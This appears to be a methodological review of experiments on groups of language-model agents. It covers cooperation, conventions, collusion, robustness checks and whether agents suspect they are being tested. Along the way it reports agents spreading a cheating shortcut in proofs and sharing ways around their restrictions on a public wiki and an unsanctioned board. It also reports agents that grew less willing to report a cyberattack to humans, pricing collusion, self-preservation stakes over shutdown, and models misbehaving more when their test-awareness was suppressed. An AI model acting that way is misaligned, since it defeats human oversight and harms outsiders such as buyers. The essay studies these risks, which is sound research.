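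| Reports of each kind | Equal weights | False reports count three times | Triple weight that also grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, the agent can protect its reputation by mixing in accurate reports, but under the growing penalty it loses almost all its influence. This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and misaligned agent type.

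### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

A group that follows its own norms can still harm people outside it. Suppose two agents sell the same product to 100 buyers. Each unit costs 6 to supply, and each buyer will pay up to 10 for one. If both agents charge 10, each sells to half of the buyers and earns 200. Either could charge 9, win all the buyers and earn 300, so each gives up 100 for the other's benefit. Their cooperation makes the buyers pay 400 more in total than they would if competition pushed the price down to cost. A seller that punished the other for cutting its price would be enforcing a norm that harms the buyers.

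In collusion, members of a group cooperate to gain at outsiders' expense. Sellers can end up with high prices without explicitly agreeing to them. Ye and Steinhardt cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) in which language-model agents competing for profit converged on prices above the competitive level.

The cheating in the DeepMind swarm does not fit this description well. The agents competed for credit, and the shortcut spread through the library whether or not the agent that found it wanted to help anyone. The agents that objected were the ones that gave up credit, and their protests also helped the researchers, who wanted genuine proofs.

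Clark describes another incident in which agents did help each other. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a public German wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions, although they were supposed only to read the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents under test also exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

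Training agents for the good of their group may not make them more open with people outside it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested agents at several stages of training on collective rewards. The agents kept refusing to join a cyberattack, even when peers controlled by the researchers pressed them to, but became less likely to report the attack to humans. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this change. The decline in reporting lasted in this scenario and in one about taking control from humans, but reversed in a third about whistleblowing. One possible cause is that training never rewarded agents for reporting problems to outsiders, but the experiments do not isolate it.

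## What a group experiment allows one to infer about AI systems

When agents cooperate, enforce a norm or form a culture in an experiment, several other assumptions must be true before we can conclude that AI systems will do the same in the world. Each assumption has a control that could show it is false.

| What has to be true | A control that could show it is false |
|---|---|
| Interaction, not common training, produced the result | Agents that never interact |
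| The result survives changes of wording, labels and payoffs | Reworded prompts, relabelled options, unfamiliar games |
| It recurs in other models and their successors | Replayed histories, mixed model families |
| The agents' memory, tools and stakes resemble those in use | Comparison with records of agents at work |
| The agents would act the same if they did not suspect a test | Random assignment of hints that it is a test |

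In an open space such as Moltbook, it must also be true that no hidden operator was steering the agents.

### What agents do without each other

Agreement in a group is very little evidence of a convention if the agents would mostly make the same choice without interacting. Suppose 24 agents repeatedly choose between A and B, and in the end 22 of them choose A. If agents that never interact pick A 90% of the time, an average of 21.6 out of 24 would pick A anyway. The table gives the results for other starting preferences.

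| Isolated agents' probability of picking A | Chance that two isolated agents match | Chance that at least 22 of 24 isolated agents pick the same letter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 58% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 82% | 56% |

Interaction may still have had some effect. If each agent alone picks A 90% of the time, 24 isolated agents would all pick A only 8% of the time, so if 20 sessions in a row ended unanimously, interaction must have led the last few agents to choose A. But it would not have determined which letter the group settled on. Adding newcomers to a group that uses B, as in the test for culture, would show whether they adopt B despite their own preference for A.

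In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) had agents rate claims from 0 to 100, see each other's ratings and revise their own. Like Perez and colleagues in their study of rewritten texts, Yang used different starting points to see whether the model's prior determined the outcome. Groups that only average their opinions should end near their starting average.

On debatable topics such as remote work, groups of all four models tested stayed close to their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their starting average, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at theirs. Since ratings cannot fall below zero, Yang also used questions with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). Groups of Qwen3.7-Max ended near 71 whether they started low or high,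 while groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept their starting average. Each combination was run only three times, but the differences between these models were large. Two groups can therefore reach agreement for different reasons.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that agents with common training need not produce uniform outcomes. Agents differ in their prompts and histories, and experiments have produced a range of conventions and forms of polarization. This is a good argument against the claim that interaction never matters, but variety across experiments does not show that interaction caused the agreement in any particular one.

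La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, examined how researchers support claims of emergence, meaning that a group has properties its members lack on their own. Of more than 60 papers, only a few defined clear measures. Most described the behaviour that the researchers found most notable. La Malfa and colleagues consider the objection that biologists also study emergence by observing flocks and ant colonies. Observation is a reasonable start, but with a few extra model calls, researchers can also rerun a group with agents that ignore each other, which a biologist cannot easily do with birds.

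### Wording, labels and payoffs

Changing the format of a prompt can turn a cooperative group into an uncooperative one. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described the agent as strategic and eager to maximise its payoff, either in a paragraph or in a list. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

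Each condition for GPT-5.2 had 30 independent runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between conditions. Other changes mattered much less, and presenting the history of the game differently usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. A researcher therefore cannot assume that every result is fragile, and cannot guess which changes will matter.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often agents cooperated, even though it does not change which choice earns more. The size of this effect differed between prompt languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently.

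Agreement within a group also depends on what the prompt tells agents about their peers, which makes it a poor guide to whether the group is right. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents debated exam questions. When the prompts described all their relationships as negative, agreement fell proportionally more than accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. For open-weight models on one set of questions, agreement fell by 41% to 54% and accuracy by 8% to 14%.

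The names of the options can affect how often agents cooperate, because models may favour certain letters, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found in repeated games. Suppose agents cooperate 70% of the time when the cooperative option is called A and 50% when it is called B. If the effects of the label and of the option itself simply add up, agents would cooperate 60% of the time without any letter preference, and the label A adds 10 percentage points. Researchers who tested only one labelling could not separate these effects. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always listed the options as A and then B in its main experiment, and describes the effect of swapping them as an open question.

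*Who Is the Influencer?* avoids most of these problems. Its agents choose between meaningless five-letter strings, shown in a new order for every query, and the prompt mentions neither a reward nor a goal of agreement. This makes the result easier to interpret, but because the task offers no reward, it cannot test whether agents will give up a reward.

Changing a game's labels does not make it unfamiliar to a model, as the data-leakage dispute showed. However, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models played prisoner's dilemma tournaments in distinct styles, which would be surprising if they were all repeating the same textbook answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally.

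Familiar games may make agents look more capable than they are. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do, then calculated the best response to that expectation. That response would have earned more than the model's own choices in 8.5% of trials in games with two options, and in 28.1% with three. A stronger test would use a game in which the textbook answer loses, such as the ultimatum game with altered payoffs that most open-weight models failed.

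### Other models and their successors

A pattern found in five out of five models may still be absent from a sixth. Even if the five were a random sample of all models, a pattern shared by only 55% of models would appear in all five about 5% of the time. Real samples are less informative than random ones because models learn from much of the same text.

Successors can also differ from earlier models. According to the survey by van Duijn and colleagues, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. Those models are now old, but newer ones are also unpredictable. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) prompted models to write aggressive strategies. Claude 4.6's strategies cooperated about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated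 with each other 41% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Newer models may also agree more readily. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed majorities more strictly and was less stubborn. A critical mass measured in older models may therefore be wrong for newer ones.

Researchers can check for such differences with little computation by replaying histories, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did when they gave other models Gemini's records from a stage when its groups still disagreed a lot. Claude's agreement rate of 95.4% is high for a single decision, but if each decision independently had that chance of matching, 25 in a row would match only 31% of the time. Replaying histories can therefore show that two models differ, but a match does not guarantee that their groups will reach the same outcome.

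### Copies of oneself

Many experiments fill a group with copies of one model, which may make the group unusually cooperative. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and found that outcomes in four games improved when the paired models were similar. In one game, partners guessed each other's secret words. Similar models may do well in this game because they understand each other, without either giving anything up.

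*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling an agent how similar its partner was. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with a stated similarity between 0% and 100%. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they first did at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated above that level. With ten samples per level, its true rate at 80% similarity could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

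An agent can cooperate with a similar partner for entirely selfish reasons. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Let $b$ be the probability that the partner makes the same choice. If the partner would otherwise do the opposite, cooperating is better when

$$3b>b+5(1-b),$$

so when $b$ exceeds about 71%. If the partner would otherwise defect, cooperating earns $3b$ and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is only 33%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning. The reasoning often mentioned the model's own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players.

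Critics of this logic object that choosing to cooperate does not cause the partner to cooperate. Relying on this kind of cooperation in practice would also be risky, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate concern for another agent from self-interest. Agents earned fictional credits and needed 10 per round to avoid being shut down. In some rounds, an agent could accept its own shutdown so that another agent would receive 10,000 credits. Claude Fable 5.1 did this for nearly any partner. GPT-5.6 Sol often did it when the prompt called the other agent its "continuation", but hardly ever when the prompt called it a "fork". The prompts otherwise described the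 two in the same way, as having a copy of everything in the agent's context. Self-interest gives no reason to treat them differently, so the researchers infer that GPT-5.6 Sol placed some value on a continuation for its own sake.

Why an agent cooperates affects whether it will cooperate in other settings. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy even when their interests conflict, but one that helps only because copies usually want the same thing should stop. Perrault and Wilder make this point about OpenAI agents that gave up some of their own chances of success to help others during training. The available evidence does not show which explanation is right in those cases.

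### Memory, tools and stakes

La Malfa and colleagues argue that most groups of language models lack basic features of multi-agent systems, a field that dates to the 1980s. Models learn to answer users rather than to deal with other agents. Their environments consist mostly of text, and the models usually act in a fixed order or all at once. The researchers found only 22 works that modelled or discussed agents acting at their own pace, compared with a list of more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents.

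Timing can change the result of even a simple game. Suppose one agent uses the letter Q and another uses M, and each adopts the other's letter after a mismatch. If both switch at once, they swap letters and mismatch again, but if one switches first, they agree.

Part of this criticism does not apply to some later groups. DeepMind's mathematical agents, for example, worked on problems at the same time and competed to submit proofs first. La Malfa and colleagues also cite developers who prefer simple workflows with a central coordinator. An experiment with fixed turns may represent such a workflow well, but one can infer less from it about agents that meet without a coordinator.

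The stakes are harder to make realistic. A model cannot receive money, and Perrault and Wilder point out that nobody knows whether it would want any. They relied on models' willingness to play along with fictional credits and also offered tasks the models seemed to prefer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, would give up some credits to do data annotation instead of tutoring. Offering preferred tasks gives a second way to measure sacrifice, but the choice still takes place in a simulated world. The researchers expect their results to be of limited use in predicting behaviour in new settings.

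Simulations of people have a similar problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 of them and found that many relied only on judgements of whether the agents seemed believable. They judged the studies by operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show this.

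Reproducing a known social pattern is not enough to validate a simulation, because different causes can produce the same pattern. In one reviewed simulation, an early like or dislike influenced later votes on a comment, as it does among people, but the effect was stronger among the agents. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make validation harder because the models misrepresent social groups and invent things, and nobody can fully explain their outputs.

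Even researchers interested in the agents themselves need records of deployed agents for comparison if they want to predict what deployed agents will do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds coherence checks for language-model actors to standard methods for validating simulations. These checks can reveal that an agent contradicts itself, but they cannot show that a consistent agent resembles a deployed one.

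### Suspicion of a test

Models often have good reason to suspect a test, because a prompt about two players, fixed payoffs and ten rounds resembles few real jobs. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) notes that this suspicion could change behaviour in either direction. Safety training might make a model behave better when it thinks someone is watching, but the model might also act more freely if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

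The simplest way to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested is to search its reasoning for mentions of a test. Perrault and Wilder did this for 400 responses per model. In one version of their game, the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, so the share of responses that don't mention this shows how much such a search can miss.

| Model | Mentions in the basic version | Mentions when told it was an evaluation |
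|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in only four of its 400 responses across all versions. Suppose that all GLM agents that were told about the evaluation believed it, and that suspicious agents in the basic version were equally likely to mention it. Then about $19/46\approx41\%$ of GLM agents in the basic version suspected a test. The same rough calculation gives 14% for Claude. The true figures could be quite different, but a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

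Agents also behaved differently when told about the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM became less cooperative, and Claude began to favour copies of itself over others. But the prompt also defined success as a high average number of credits, so the new goal may have caused the change. To isolate the effect of suspecting a test, researchers would have to mention a test to a random half of the groups and keep the goal the same for all of them.

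*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that gives better evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested can affect how it acts. Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing to make the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. In some scenarios designed to tempt the model, this made it more likely to misbehave. An experiment with a suspicious model could therefore underestimate misconduct.

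Perrault and Wilder warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal because the model inferred what someone wanted it to do. Models also make such inferences at work, with real consequences. This is a fair reply to the claim that test behaviour means nothing, but it does not justify assuming that a model will infer the same thing at work as it did in the test.

### Repeated sessions and predictions made in advance

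Each condition needs several sessions, even when every member is an AI agent. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that single conversations between models varied widely and that regular patterns of agreement appeared only when the researchers combined many conversations.

Even with enough sessions, researchers can mislead themselves by deciding afterwards what counts as a result. It is easy to find 20 outcomes to measure in a group of agents. If these outcomes are independent and the experiment affected none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold of $p<0.05$.

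*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* proposes an audit card to limit this freedom. Researchers state their claim, register which features of the experiment they will change, and specify what would count as the result holding up. They can then report that the claim is robust, holds only within a certain scope, depends on the implementation, or remains uncertain. For example, if cooperation persists when the model is changed but disappears when the prompt is reformatted as a list, the claim depends on the implementation.

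One objection is that experiments with people are sensitive to wording too. The paper accepts this, but replies that other fields have developed ways to deal with it. Another objection is that nobody can test every combination of prompt, model and network. The paper therefore requires fewer checks of a study that suggests a hypothesis than of one that informs policy. This seems reasonable, as long as researchers say what they left out.

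### Why single models are not enough

Some risks may appear only when agents interact, so testing models one at a time could miss them, however careful the tests are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats these risks as a separate subject, and Kundu and colleagues cite it for the view that strategic agents pose new safety risks in multi-agent systems.

Yang found that tests outside a group can be a misleading guide to how a group behaves. In written discussions among six agents, Claude groups ended close to agreement, with a spread of 3 points, while DeepSeek groups stayed far apart. When agents saw only one other agent's numerical rating, however, DeepSeek moved 43% of the way towards it and Claude only 15%, which would suggest that DeepSeek groups agree more easily.

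Part of the reversal comes from the switch from numbers to text. GPT-5.5 moved less than DeepSeek when shown a number, but more when shown an argument. When Yang measured how agents responded to a group's written opinions, the results predicted fairly well which of 16 models would converge (a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread). A test of one agent can therefore be useful if it closely resembles the interaction the agent will face.

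Developers can avoid much of the uncertainty about other models and prompts by testing the system they plan to use. A company that intends to run 50 copies of a model with a certain prompt, memory and set of tools can test that group many times, and repeat the tests when it changes the model. The agents may still suspect they are being tested, and real work may present situations the company did not think of. But the tests can reveal that the company's own agents all crowd onto one road or accept a colleague's invented contact list, even if the company does not know how AI systems behave in general.
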